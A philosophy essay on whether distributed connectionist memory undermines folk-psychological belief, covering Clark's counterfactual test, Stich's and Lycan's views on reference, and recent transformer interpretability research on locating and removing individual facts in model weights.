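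Individual efficacy requires only that such questions usually have definite answers, so a network would not conflict with common sense just because a few of them had none.

### Clark's counterfactual test

In *Radical Ascent* (1991), an exchange with Stich, Andy Clark accepted that believers must satisfy individual efficacy but denied that this requires propositional modularity. For a being that met his other conditions for having beliefs, he used a counterfactual test to identify which beliefs caused a given action. A belief was a cause if the agent would not have performed the action without it.

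In Clark's example, as Stich reports it, someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. He would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but he would still have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. By this test, the first belief was a cause of his action and the second was not, which matches ordinary judgment. The test does not require us to locate either belief, and Clark thought it would work even for a network whose storage was, in his words, "inextricably mushy".

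It is less clear what the test requires us to imagine. In Stich's wording, the first conditional is "If I hadn't seen the crash", which removes only an event. The conditional about cats removes a long-standing belief, and there may be several ways to do that in a network with shared weights.

We can see the problem in the small memory that stored "dogs have fur" and "fish have scales" in the same four weights. Take the version in which the keys overlap with a cosine of 0.5, and suppose that training has made both answers exactly right. There are two ways to remove the dog fact. We can subtract v₁k₁ᵀ, which uses the key for dogs, or v₁d₁ᵀ, which uses the vector we corrected for the overlap. Either way, the network's answer for dogs drops to (0, 0). But their effects on the answer for fish differ:

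Subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ: (1, 2) − 0.5 × (3, 1) = (−0.5, 1.5)

Subtracting v₁d₁ᵀ: (1, 2) − 0 × (3, 1) = (1, 2)

So whether the network would have given the same answer about fish without the dog fact depends on which of the two ways it lacks that fact.

Clark could say that we should consider the alternative most like the actual network, which is how philosophers usually treat counterfactuals. But subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ changes the weights less, while subtracting v₁d₁ᵀ changes the network's behavior less. I suspect most people would choose the second, because when they imagine someone who doesn't believe that cats have fur, they leave the rest of that person's beliefs alone. But if they choose that alternative because it preserves the network's other answers, the fact that it preserves them is no evidence that the belief had no part in producing them.

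Too many beliefs may also pass the test. If the caller had not believed that something had happened on the road, he would not have believed that there had been a crash, and so he would not have dialled. His vaguer belief therefore passes, though it may have contributed nothing to his dialling beyond what the belief about the crash did.

### When another belief takes over

Stich objected to Clark's test on different grounds. Suppose that Clouseau's belief about the train led him to infer that the butler was lying, and that his belief about the hotel played no part. Without the train belief, he might not have drawn that conclusion, or the less salient hotel belief might have come to mind and led him to it instead. In the second case, the train belief fails the test even though it was the cause.

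Stich added that this is ordinary, since people often have several beliefs that could lead to the same conclusion, or several combinations of beliefs and desires that could lead to the same action. The 1990 example of Alice already had this structure, because the desire she did not act on might have led her to the same action.

Clark might reply that we should describe the inference more precisely. Without the train belief, Clouseau would have needed a moment to remember the hotel, so he would not have drawn the inference exactly when he did. This gives the right verdict on the train belief, but it makes too many other things causes. Suppose Clouseau's belief that lunch was ready slowed him down by a tenth of a second. Without that belief, he would have drawn the inference earlier, so by this standard the belief was also a cause of his conclusion that the butler was lying.

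A better reply holds different things fixed. Suppose that each of Clouseau's beliefs can contribute 1.0 towards the conclusion, and that he draws it if the total exceeds 0.8. The train belief contributes whenever he has it, but the hotel belief contributes only if the train belief doesn't. In Clouseau's actual situation, the train belief contributes 1.0, the hotel belief contributes 0, and he concludes that the butler is lying.

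| What we change | Train route | Hotel route | Total | Does he infer that the butler is lying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Remove the train belief | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Remove the hotel belief | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Remove the train belief and hold the hotel route at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Remove the hotel belief and hold the train route at 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |

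Clark's test compares the first row with the next two. Clouseau draws the inference in all three, so neither belief counts as a cause, and the test cannot distinguish the one he used from the one he didn't. In the last two rows, we hold the other route at the value it actually had. Removing the train belief then prevents the inference, while removing the hotel belief does not, so the train belief counts as a cause, as we would ordinarily say. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, among others, have proposed formal definitions of causation that involve holding such routes fixed.

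The repair needs an addition for cases where both routes are active and the total is 2.0. If we remove either belief and hold the other route at its actual value, the total is still 1.0, so neither belief makes a difference. But it would be odd to say that Clouseau's conclusion had no cause. We can instead ask whether each route's actual contribution would have been enough without the other. Each contributed 1.0, which would have been enough, so Clouseau used both beliefs to infer that the butler was lying. In the original case, the hotel route contributed nothing, so it is not a cause under this rule, even though it could have contributed.

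If the routes can be partly active, it can be less clear which belief Clouseau relied on. Suppose the train route contributes 1.0 and the hotel route 0.1. Removing the hotel belief makes no difference, and 0.1 would not have been enough by itself, so we can reasonably say that he relied on the train belief. But suppose the train route contributes only 0.75. The total is 0.85, and he draws the inference only because of the extra 0.1. Both beliefs are now necessary, although one contributed more than seven times as much as the other. People might say that he relied mainly on the train belief, which is a definite answer but doesn't treat every belief as either active or idle.

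### Setting the routes separately

To fill in the last two rows of the table, we had to set one route while holding the other fixed. This is easy in a semantic network, because each proposition has its own node. The question is whether we can do it in a network with distributed storage.

The difficulty comes from superposition, where the same units or weights encode more than one belief, rather than from spreading a belief across many units. If Clouseau's train belief used fifty units and his hotel belief used a different fifty, we could hold one group fixed and change the other as easily as we could with single nodes.

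Even superposition is not always an obstacle. Suppose that both routes run through the same two units. The train belief gives the units the values 0.6 and 0.8, and the hotel belief gives them the values 0.8 and −0.6. To get the total, the next unit multiplies the first value by 1.4 and the second by 0.2 and adds the results:

Train: 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.0

Hotel: 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.0

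Suppose that only the train pattern is present. If we silence the second unit, the total falls to 0.84 and Clouseau still draws the inference. If we silence the first, it falls to 0.16 and he doesn't. We can't tell from either result which belief he used, because each unit is part of both routes. But the two patterns are perpendicular, so we can measure how much of each is present and change one without changing the other. If we take away the train pattern and keep the hotel pattern at zero, both units go to 0 and Clouseau does not draw the inference. The repaired test therefore needs routes that we can set separately, even if they share units.

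The test fails where two beliefs produce the same pattern, as they might if the pattern represents only that something is wrong with the butler's story. From that point on, the network is in the same state whichever belief was at work, so any difference lies earlier in the processing. Network A has little room for an earlier difference, because it has one hidden layer and its only input is the sentence it is classifying.

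Network A's closest counterpart to Clouseau's inference is its answer to "Cats have legs", which it was not trained on. Because the codes overlap, the training sentences about dogs' legs, dogs' fur and cats' fur determine how its hidden units respond to that sentence. The same is true if we replace fur with paws or fleas, so any one of three sets of training sentences would be enough.

We can then ask whether the network based its answer about cats' legs on what it had learned about fur, paws or fleas. If we retrained it without the two lessons about fur, it would probably still answer "true", because the lessons about paws and fleas would remain. The same would probably happen if we left out only the lessons about paws or only those about fleas, so none of the three sets passes Clark's test. We cannot repair the test by removing the contribution of fur while holding those of paws and fleas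 fixed, because the network has no such separate contributions. All three sets of lessons determine the same four sums in the hidden layer.

Here the question does seem to have no answer, as Ramsey and colleagues claimed. But people may not expect one. Someone who assumes that an unfamiliar cat has legs is probably not relying on one particular memory of a cat or a dog either. The example is more like an expectation formed from long experience than like Clouseau's inference, which starts from two specific things he knows. To show that distributed networks conflict with common sense about Clouseau, one would need a network that can draw such an inference, and Network A can't.

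### Whether every stored belief is always at work

Ramsey and colleagues argue that because the propositions stored in Network A share weights, it makes no sense to ask whether a particular proposition played a causal role in producing an answer. But the shared weights seem to support a different conclusion, that many or all of the stored propositions help to produce every answer. In that case the question would make sense, and the answer to it would usually be yes.

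This view, causal holism, would supply the definite answers that individual efficacy requires, but those answers would be wrong. People are willing to say that Clouseau relied on his beliefs about both the hotel and the train, but not that he also relied on his belief that penguins are birds.

But shared weights do not establish causal holism. In the two-fact memory with perpendicular keys, the dog fact's effects on the answer about fish cancel exactly. In a larger network, such effects should cancel only approximately. Suppose Clouseau's train belief contributes 1.0, and each of 100 unrelated beliefs adds or subtracts 0.01 at random. Together, the unrelated beliefs typically shift the total by about 0.1, so it will usually stay above 0.8. Removing one of them changes the total by only 0.01, which will hardly ever matter, while removing the train belief will almost always prevent the inference.

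Ramsey and colleagues require an unused belief to be "causally inert", and a belief that contributes 0.01 is not quite inert. I doubt that ordinary people are committed to the contribution being exactly zero. When they say that Clouseau's beliefs about penguins had nothing to do with his conclusion, they would presumably be satisfied to learn that those beliefs made no difference to it.

The number of unrelated beliefs matters, though. With 10,000 of them, the typical shift is about 1.0, as large as the contribution of the train belief. Whether Clouseau draws the inference would then depend as much on the unrelated beliefs together as on the train belief, even though hardly any of them would make a difference alone. A mind like that would conflict with the ordinary picture of inference. Whether a distributed network is like this depends on how many things it has stored and how much they interfere,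 so we cannot tell just from the fact that its weights are shared.

### Reasons without separate causes

One could avoid these difficulties by denying that reasons have to be causes. Clark later moved in this direction in the book that Stich reviewed. On such a view, when we say that Alice went in order to see her assistant, we might be placing her trip in a wider pattern. She goes to his desk before she turns on her computer, she is disappointed if he is out, and she would have stayed at home if he had been ill.

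This fits much of what people look for when they ask about someone's reasons. It works less well for Clouseau, who may draw his inference in a moment and then do nothing to indicate which belief he used. His later reactions might help. If he relied on his belief about the train, we would expect him to reconsider when someone tells him that the morning train was running after all. But he might remember the hotel at once and stick to his conclusion, just as he would if he had relied on his belief about the hotel from the start. If the two cases never differ in anything he does, a defender of the wider pattern has to deny that there was a fact about which belief he used, or look inside him for the difference.

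### How to test a trained network

Researchers can inspect the inside of an artificial network in a way that nobody can yet inspect Clouseau's brain. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a theory of causation to explain what it takes for a system to carry out a computation over representations. On this theory, a simple causal model is an accurate higher-level description of a more complicated system only if, roughly, changing a variable in the model has the same effect as making the matching change inside the system.

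The table of Clouseau's two routes is a model of this simple kind. To test whether a network fits it, we would need to find a state of the network that matches each route, which could be a pattern across many units. We would then change these states and see whether the network's answers change as the table predicts. Finding the information in the network would not be enough, because a state can carry information that no later processing uses.

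Suppose a network has learned that the village hotel closes for the winter and that the morning train no longer runs. We give it only the butler's story and ask whether he is lying, so that it has to supply these facts itself, and we record its internal states. We do the same with a version of the story that has a different train, one the network has learned is still running. Then we run the original story again, but replace the states that seem to carry the information about the train with those from the second run. We hold the states that seem to carry the information about the hotel at their original values, so that the network cannot switch to relying on that information. We repeat the experiment with the hotel and the train reversed.

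| Replace the train states, hold the hotel states fixed | Replace the hotel states, hold the train states fixed | What the network probably used |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes | The answer stays the same | The train |
| The answer stays the same | The answer changes | The hotel |
| The answer changes | The answer changes | Both, and it needed both |
| The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same | Both, with either sufficient, or something else entirely |

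We can separate the two possibilities in the last row by replacing both sets of states at once. If the answer changes, each route was probably enough without the other. If it doesn't, the network was relying on something else, or we replaced the wrong states. We could also replace the train states without holding the hotel states fixed. If the answer changes only when we hold them fixed, the hotel route was a backup, as in Stich's objection to Clark.

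A network could pass these tests without having anything like Clouseau's beliefs. It might have learned from detective stories that people who mention a particular train are often lying, and the withdrawn train's name might appear in more of those stories than the other train's. Replacing the train states would then change the answer, even though the network had stored an association between the train and liars, not the proposition that the train no longer runs. We could check this by testing many trains, some running and some withdrawn, matched for how often they appear in such stories. If the answers still depended on whether the train was running, we would have better reason to describe the route as the belief that the train is out of service.

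## From missing belief states to the denial of belief

Suppose that human memory works like Network A, that no test can find separate belief states in it, and that common sense requires beliefs to be separate states. Common sense would then be wrong about what beliefs are like. It would not follow that nobody has beliefs, since people are often badly mistaken about things that exist.

Ramsey and colleagues expect almost everyone to agree, even without evidence from neural networks, that folk psychology is incomplete and partly inaccurate, because otherwise nobody would need experimental psychology. In their view, we should prefer a rival theory if it predicts more accurately, gives better explanations of more things, and fits neighbouring theories at least as well. But a rival could meet all these conditions and still be a theory of belief, so an eliminativist also has to show that the rival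 is about something else.

### Planets, atoms and caloric

Copernicus's astronomy was an ontologically conservative change of theory because it kept the planets, even though it changed which things counted as planets. Ptolemy had counted the Sun as one, and Copernicus put the Sun at the centre and made the Earth a planet. Physicists likewise kept sound when they reduced it to waves. The kinetic theory of heat was ontologically radical because it eliminated caloric. Chemists also gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released.

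It is not obvious when a new theory shows that an old entity never existed and when it shows only that the entity was misdescribed. Physicists could have said that caloric had been the kinetic energy of molecules all along and that their predecessors had described it badly. Ramsey and colleagues say that, without a general test, the best we can do is ask whether the old and new entities seem "deeply and fundamentally different". Moving molecules seem very different from an "exquisitely elastic" fluid, so we conclude that there was no caloric. They admit that nobody has an easy way to measure such differences, so the conclusion remains a judgment call.

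These judgments vary a lot. Ramsey and colleagues cite Paul Feyerabend, and perhaps Thomas Kuhn, as philosophers for whom fairly small differences between theories are enough to suggest a radical change. Some have entertained the idea that Ptolemy's planets did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues object that "Eliminativist arguments can't be that easy." They also concede that the change from classical to quantum mechanics, Smolensky's comparison for connectionism, was plausibly conservative. Egan adds that quantum physics doesn't vindicate the common-sense view of tables and chairs, but that nobody should infer from this that tables and chairs don't exist.

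Atoms are perhaps the most useful comparison for a defender of belief. Nineteenth-century chemists generally took atoms to be indivisible. Physicists then found electrons and nuclei inside them, but nobody concluded that there were no atoms, because atoms still explained what chemists had used them to explain, such as why elements combine in fixed proportions. A defender could say that people were similarly wrong to think beliefs are separate, but that beliefs still exist. An eliminativist would answer that if beliefs cannot act separately, they no longer explain what we mainly use them to explain, such as why Alice went to the office or how Clouseau reached his conclusion.

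So the judgment depends partly on how much of that job needs separate states, and predicting Alice's trip does not need them. Corbi notes that we may still accept an approximate match between two theories when their terms differ in how vague they are, and that we should expect this when we compare common sense with science. If he is right, a distributed memory would not need to contain an exact counterpart of every belief.

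The history of heat is also less favorable to eliminativism than the usual summary suggests. Antoine Lavoisier and his collaborators introduced the word "caloric" for the supposed substance that makes things hot. Physicists later dropped that word but kept "heat", which people had used long before anyone proposed the substance. "Belief" is an old everyday word too, so perhaps we would keep it and drop only the philosophers' term "functionally discrete state". But an old everyday word can still name something that doesn't exist, as "witch" does.

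### Lycan's liberal view

In a 1988 book that Ramsey and colleagues quote, William Lycan was willing to give up "fairly large chunks" of the everyday theory of belief without concluding that there are no beliefs. He expected "belief" to refer to some kind of inner state that carries information, even if that state has only a few of the properties people usually attribute to beliefs. He favored a theory of reference he took from Hilary Putnam, on which a word can refer to something because of how people came to use it, even if they describe the thing badly. Lycan compared "belief" to "water", a word people used to refer to water long before they knew what it was made of.

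Ramsey and colleagues replied that Lycan's view would protect too many theoretical entities from elimination. Lavoisier explained burning by oxygen instead of phlogiston, and everyone agrees that this showed there is no phlogiston. On Lycan's view, they said, it is hard to see why we should not say instead that phlogiston exists and is oxygen, and that earlier chemists were wrong about many of its properties.

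Oxygen is a poor candidate for phlogiston, however. Burning things were supposed to give off phlogiston, but they take up oxygen. Joseph Priestley, who believed in phlogiston, called oxygen "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it was air with the phlogiston taken out. Lycan could therefore deny that oxygen is phlogiston and still be liberal about belief. A distributed memory that lets someone answer questions about dogs and act sensibly around them has much more in common with what people call belief than oxygen has with phlogiston.

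Lycan's view has more trouble with individual beliefs. Network A's weights and biases are an inner state that carries information, but this single state carries information about all sixteen sentences. If "belief" refers to that state, the belief that dogs have fur and the belief that cats have paws are not two states, though they might be two facts about one state, much as one map can be accurate about both a river and a church. This would make it true that someone believes each proposition, but it would not explain how one belief could act without the other.

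Lycan also expected "belief" to refer to a natural kind. If Ramsey and colleagues are right about projectable features, connectionist psychologists would find no natural kind corresponding to the belief that dogs have fur. But there might be a natural kind corresponding to belief in general, if all believers store information in the same distributed way.

### Stich's change of mind

In 1991, Stich wrote that this reply to Lycan had been "a mistake". He had noticed that eliminativists rarely explain how they get from the claim that common sense is wrong about many features of beliefs to the conclusion that there are no beliefs. They often write as though a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything a theory says about them. That assumption would supply the missing step, but every theory we now accept probably contains at least a few false claims. If a few were enough to show that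 a theory's entities do not exist, then probably nothing we now believe in exists.

In 1990, Stich and his co-authors thought the correct theory of reference must lie somewhere between this demanding rule and Lycan's permissive one. By 1991, Stich thought no theory of reference was correct for such cases. Philosophers usually test these theories against people's intuitions. Suppose the story of Jonah grew out of tall tales about an ordinary man, and somebody else really survived for three days inside a great fish. Most people's intuition is that "Jonah" refers to the ordinary man. If intuitions like this are the evidence, Stich argued, then a theory of reference describes the tacit assumptions behind them, and there is no reason to expect those assumptions to settle every case, including cases remote from everyday life.

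Stich supported this with an exercise in which you imagine that the main claims of a theory you accept turn out to be false one after another, and ask at each step whether its central term still refers to anything. In his experience, most people who try this often have no clear intuition once the theory is seriously mistaken. He concluded that if folk psychology is seriously mistaken, the question of whether "believes that dogs have fur" is true of anyone has no answer. Eliminativism would then be neither true nor false. If folk psychology is not seriously mistaken, the eliminativist has no argument.

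Stich admitted that this rests on an empirical claim about people's intuitions, which he did not have enough data to defend properly. The claim also fits badly with the standard examples. Phlogiston theory is seriously mistaken, yet hardly anyone hesitates to say that there is no phlogiston. Stich could reply that chemists settled the matter by dropping the word, when they could have kept it for something else, such as the gas we now call hydrogen, which Richard Kirwan had identified with phlogiston. But then people could presumably settle whether beliefs exist in the same way, and eliminativism would be something they might decide on rather than discover.

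Stich also argued that eliminativism would be uninteresting even if it had a definite truth value. Intuitively, many different kinds of link between a word and a thing count as reference. The history that connects the name "Rebecca" to his daughter is quite unlike the one that connects "quark" to quarks. A slightly different collection of links would define another relation, which he called REFERENCE*. "Believes that dogs have fur" might REFER* to many people even if it refers to nobody, and Stich saw no reason to care about one relation more than the other.

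This seems too quick. Someone who learns that "the money in my account" refers to nothing will not feel better on hearing that it REFERS* to something. Stich could answer that she is upset because she cannot pay her rent, which we can describe without mentioning reference. The same answer works for belief. If the 1990 premises are true, people's memories do not contain separate states that can act one at a time, and that would be surprising whatever we called the states they do contain.

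### The argument run backwards

Someone who accepts the 1990 conditional does not have to give up belief. Ramsey and colleagues quote a remark of John Haugeland's, that "one man's ponens is another man's tollens". Let N be the claim that human memory works like their networks, and let B be the claim that people have beliefs. We can use the conditional in either direction:

Forwards: if N, then not B; N; therefore not B.

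Backwards: if N, then not B; B; therefore not N.

Both arguments are valid, so the choice between them depends on whether N or B is more certain. As Ramsey and colleagues use the conditional, it is false only if N and B are both true, so the probability of N is at most the probability that B is false plus the probability that the conditional is false. Someone who is 99% sure that people have beliefs and certain of the conditional can give N a probability of at most 1%. If she is only 70% sure of the conditional, the limit rises to 31%.

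The same arithmetic can count against the conditional. Suppose that discoveries about the brain make her 60% sure of N while she remains 99% sure that people have beliefs. She must then be at least 59% sure that both are true, so she can be at most 41% sure of the conditional. For someone this confident that people have beliefs, new evidence for distributed memory is mostly evidence that the 1990 argument contains a mistake.

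The backwards argument has an odd consequence if our confidence that we have beliefs comes from reflection alone. We could notice that we have beliefs and conclude that our memories are not distributed in the way Ramsey and colleagues describe. It would be surprising if anyone could learn this about memory without doing experiments. The premise most likely to be wrong is that having beliefs requires separate states, since people's confidence that they have beliefs probably does not come from observing how they store them.

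Defenders of belief can avoid this by relying on the success of folk psychology. Stich reports that they regard it as an impressive empirical theory that predicts behavior far better than any competitor. On this view, B has the same kind of support as any other successful theory, and using B against a model of memory is no stranger than using chemistry against a theory in biology. But folk psychology's success supports separate belief states only where its predictions depend on them, and many ordinary predictions do not.

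In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn had already argued from the systematicity of thought that the mind is not a connectionist network at the cognitive level. Ramsey and colleagues expected them to welcome the conditional. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that the brain might be a network that implements a system of sentence-like representations. The backwards argument is compatible with this, because the 1990 conditional applies only to networks that psychologists offer as cognitive models.

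The two arguments fit together less well in other ways. Fodor and Pylyshyn say it usually makes little difference to their case whether a network represents things with single units or with patterns across many units, while the 1990 argument applies only to the second kind, distributed networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn also divide theorists of the mind into representationalists, who think psychology needs states that represent the world, and eliminativists, who think it can do without them. They count Stich's 1983 book as eliminativist but connectionists as representationalists, because they say even a subsymbolic theory posits states with meanings, though these meanings are finer than the ones words express. They could still accept the 1990 conditional, because a network might represent edges and sounds without having any state we could call the belief that dogs have fur.

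If the backwards argument succeeds, it removes one rival to symbolic theories of the mind. This matters because, as Corbi points out, the main argument for inner sentences is that they explain thought better than any alternative. But other rivals remain, because the backwards argument does not apply to networks with local storage, or to networks that store propositions in shared weights but let us separate them, as the two-fact memory does.

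### Networks as a supplement to folk psychology

A defender of belief can also agree that Network A has no identifiable inner symbols and does something psychologically interesting, and still see no reason to give up folk psychology. The network's existence would refute folk psychology only if common sense held that nothing could classify sentences as true or false without inner symbols, and it is doubtful that common sense holds this. A network that classifies sentences without inner symbols does not show that people do the same, just as aeroplanes that fly without flapping their wings do not show how birds fly.

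A theory of networks might even fill gaps in folk psychology. To explain why Henry opened the refrigerator, we say that he wanted his keys and believed they were inside. This doesn't explain how he recognised them behind the milk, or why it took him a moment to remember where they were. A theory of networks could explain both without competing with the explanation that cites his belief.

This division of labour is most convincing for abilities such as recognition. The 1990 conditional is about networks that give the best account of belief and memory themselves, so a defender has to say that the network explains how Henry stores the belief about his keys, not that it shows he has no such belief. When physiologists discovered how the stomach breaks down food, they did not show that nobody digests anything, because "digestion" had always meant whatever process does this. If "belief" similarly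 means whatever lets people store information and act on it, a network could explain belief too. But someone who says this has rejected the premise that beliefs must be separate states, and has not shown how belief could survive if the premise is true.

A network that supplements folk psychology should also help explain the cases that common sense only describes. Henry sometimes searches the bedroom while still believing that the keys are in the refrigerator, and we would like to know why that belief doesn't affect his search. Network A can't help explain this, because it can only classify the sentence it is given as true or false.

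## Whether transformers fit the 1990 premises

Network A has 73 adjustable numbers and classifies sentences about three kinds of animal, while the networks behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots have billions and answer questions about almost anything. Back-propagation trains both, but the 1990 argument may not apply to the newer networks. Ramsey and colleagues limited it to networks that psychologists offer as models of cognition and that have widely distributed storage and subsymbolic hidden units. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which do not obviously meet any of these conditions.

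### How a transformer predicts the next word

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), a model given "The cat sat on the" assigns some probability to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark". A program then picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

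The model first looks up a vector for each token in a table, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a running vector x, and each layer adds to it twice:

x → x + (what attention collects from this position and earlier ones)

x → x + (what the feed-forward network computes from x)

Researchers call these running vectors the residual stream.

Attention moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each running vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and every earlier one, by taking inner products and dividing them by a constant. Suppose that only two positions are involved, and that the comparison gives a score of 2 for "Tower" and 0 for "is". The layer turns these scores into shares that add up to 1:

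Share for "Tower" = e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88

Share for "is" = e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.12

It then adds the two values in these proportions, so most of the result comes from "Tower". Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights.

The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. Like Network A, it has one layer of hidden units between two sets of weights, but its output is a vector instead of a single truth value. Researchers who refer to a transformer's neurons usually mean these hidden units. After the last layer, the model computes its probabilities from the running vector at the final position.

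A transformer's weights stay fixed once training ends, while its activations change with every text. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) places standing beliefs in the weights and occurrent beliefs in the activations, much as Egan had suggested for earlier networks.

A transformer's many layers matter to the 1990 argument. Network A could never use one stored proposition to reach a conclusion about something else. In a transformer, one layer's result is part of the next layer's input. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas could therefore add information about Texas in one layer and use it to find Austin in a later one, even though the question doesn't mention Texas. Goldstein and Levinstein cite 2025 research that traced the intermediate steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it combined separately stored facts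 in this way.

### Following one fact through the layers

OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) has about 124 million weights and biases and uses nearly all of them for every token it predicts. Network A uses only 41 of its 73 weights and biases to classify "Dogs have fur". Some newer models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but each part they select is still used for many facts. Transformers therefore share weights at least as thoroughly as Network A does. But the 1990 condition is stricter. It requires that nobody can isolate a particular proposition, and the two-fact memory shows that isolating one can be possible even when facts share weights.

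In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to try to locate individual facts. As Chalmers describes it, they gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They next corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer. They then repeated the corrupted run, restoring the original activations at selected places to see which ones brought back "Paris".

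The numbers in this table are invented to show how the method works.

| Run | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 |
| Name corrupted | 0.10 |
| Name corrupted, vector A restored | 0.55 |
| Name corrupted, vector B restored | 0.12 |

Corrupting the name lowers the probability by 0.80. Restoring vector A recovers 0.45 of this, or 56%, while restoring vector B recovers only 2.5%. We would conclude that vector A carries most of what the model needs.

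The most important activations were at the final token in the last layer, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them. The next most important were in a middle layer. Meng and colleagues proposed that the model first combines the pieces of the name, so that the running vector at its last token identifies the Eiffel Tower. In their account, feed-forward networks in the middle layers then add stored information about the tower, including its city, and attention in later layers copies the city to the final position.

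Restoring a running vector cannot establish all of this. It would bring back "Paris" whether the vector already contained the information that the tower is in Paris or only identified the tower, leaving later layers to supply the city. Tracing also changes activations, while a claim about where a fact is stored concerns the weights. Peter Hase and colleagues had already given reason for caution about such claims by making successful edits in other layers. More recent work starts with the weights.

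### Splitting weights into components

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a method for splitting each weight matrix in a network into a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each term, or subcomponent, responds to its input along one direction, v, and contributes to the output along another, u. The two-fact memory had the same form, but we chose its terms ourselves, and here a training procedure has to find them. The subcomponents must add up to the original weights, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. To enforce this, the procedure learns an importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input, then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1, and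 the network's output should hardly change.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied this method to GPT-2 small, using just two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents in total. Two of these, in the first feed-forward network, were active only for the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one was active only for "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Smith suppressed their directions in the original model's weights. For a direction with unit vectors u and v, this means replacing W with

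W − (uᵀWv)uvᵀ

The number uᵀWv measures how strongly the matrix turns an input along v into an output along u. In the two-fact memory with perpendicular keys, this formula would subtract exactly the term for the dog fact.

Suppressing these directions made the model much less likely to name the right sport and left unrelated examples largely unaffected. For Bryant, suppressing both directions had the greatest effect, probably because "Kobe" alone is enough to suggest basketball. Christensen and Smith conclude that some facts may originate in the first feed-forward network, much earlier than Meng and colleagues had suggested.

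This result from GPT-2 small is better evidence against the claim that shared weights make facts inseparable than a result from any network built to keep facts separate, because nobody designed GPT-2 small to separate these facts. Each weight matrix in its feed-forward networks has about 2.4 million weights (768 × 3,072). Suppressing one direction can slightly change all of them, so a fact can be spread across a whole matrix and still be removable.

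The edit may have removed less than a belief, though. Without the direction for Woods, the model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", which someone who had forgotten that Woods plays golf could hardly do. The component seems to be a link from the name to the sport, whereas the proposition connects them in both directions. The component might also be broader than the proposition, if removing it also erased other facts about Woods, such as where he was born. The survival of unrelated facts doesn't rule this out, so we would have to ask the edited model other questions about Woods.

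In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They also made the test harder by searching for the combination of weakened, supposedly unimportant subcomponents that would most damage the output, rather than weakening them at random.

The difference matters when many small contributions cancel. Suppose one component, like Clouseau's train belief, contributes 1.0 to a total that must exceed 0.8, while fifty others add 0.01 each and another fifty subtract 0.01 each. Removing all 100 leaves the total at 1.0, and removing a random half typically shifts it by about 0.05. But removing only the fifty positive ones lowers it to 0.5, which changes the answer. Ramsey and colleagues require an unused belief to be causally inert, and a component comes close to meeting that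 requirement if it can be removed along with any combination of other unused components without changing the answer.

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, and they remark that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. An eliminativist might object that the method therefore assumes what it is supposed to establish. But the assumption could have failed, because if every part of the weights had mattered to every answer, no decomposition could have reproduced the model's outputs with only a few parts at a time.

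Their subcomponents do not yet look like beliefs. The behaviors they examine most closely are choosing a possessive pronoun of the right gender and closing brackets, and one pair of subcomponents detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". These are regularities in text, closer to NETtalk's rule about "c" before "e" than to the proposition that dogs have fur. These subcomponents are the clearest evidence of separable parts, but they are not propositions. The closest thing to a separable proposition comes from two sentences about athletes. Both models are also far smaller than those behind current chatbots. Transformers have widely shared weights, but whether they meet the strict 1990 condition probably depends on the particular fact and model.

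### Neurons and directions

Researchers first tried to understand networks one neuron at a time. According to Christensen and Smith, this proved infeasible because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by using a different direction in activation space for each feature, with the directions nearly perpendicular to one another. Each unit then contributes to many features.

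A single unit in a transformer can still have a meaning we can put into words, even if the network learned only from text. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found individual neurons in the Llama-2 models that reliably tracked where a place is or when an event happened. Transformers therefore do not meet the second 1990 condition if it applies to every unit, although they seem to meet it for many units.

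Researchers have had more success matching concepts to directions in a model's activations than to individual neurons. Using learned feature dictionaries, which describe an activation pattern as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, they have found directions in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge and many other concepts.

A network whose neurons are all uninterpretable could still contain the parts of a belief if the right combinations of neurons, or directions, had meanings. The subsymbolic condition therefore needs to cover directions as well as units, and transformers fit the extended condition much less well.

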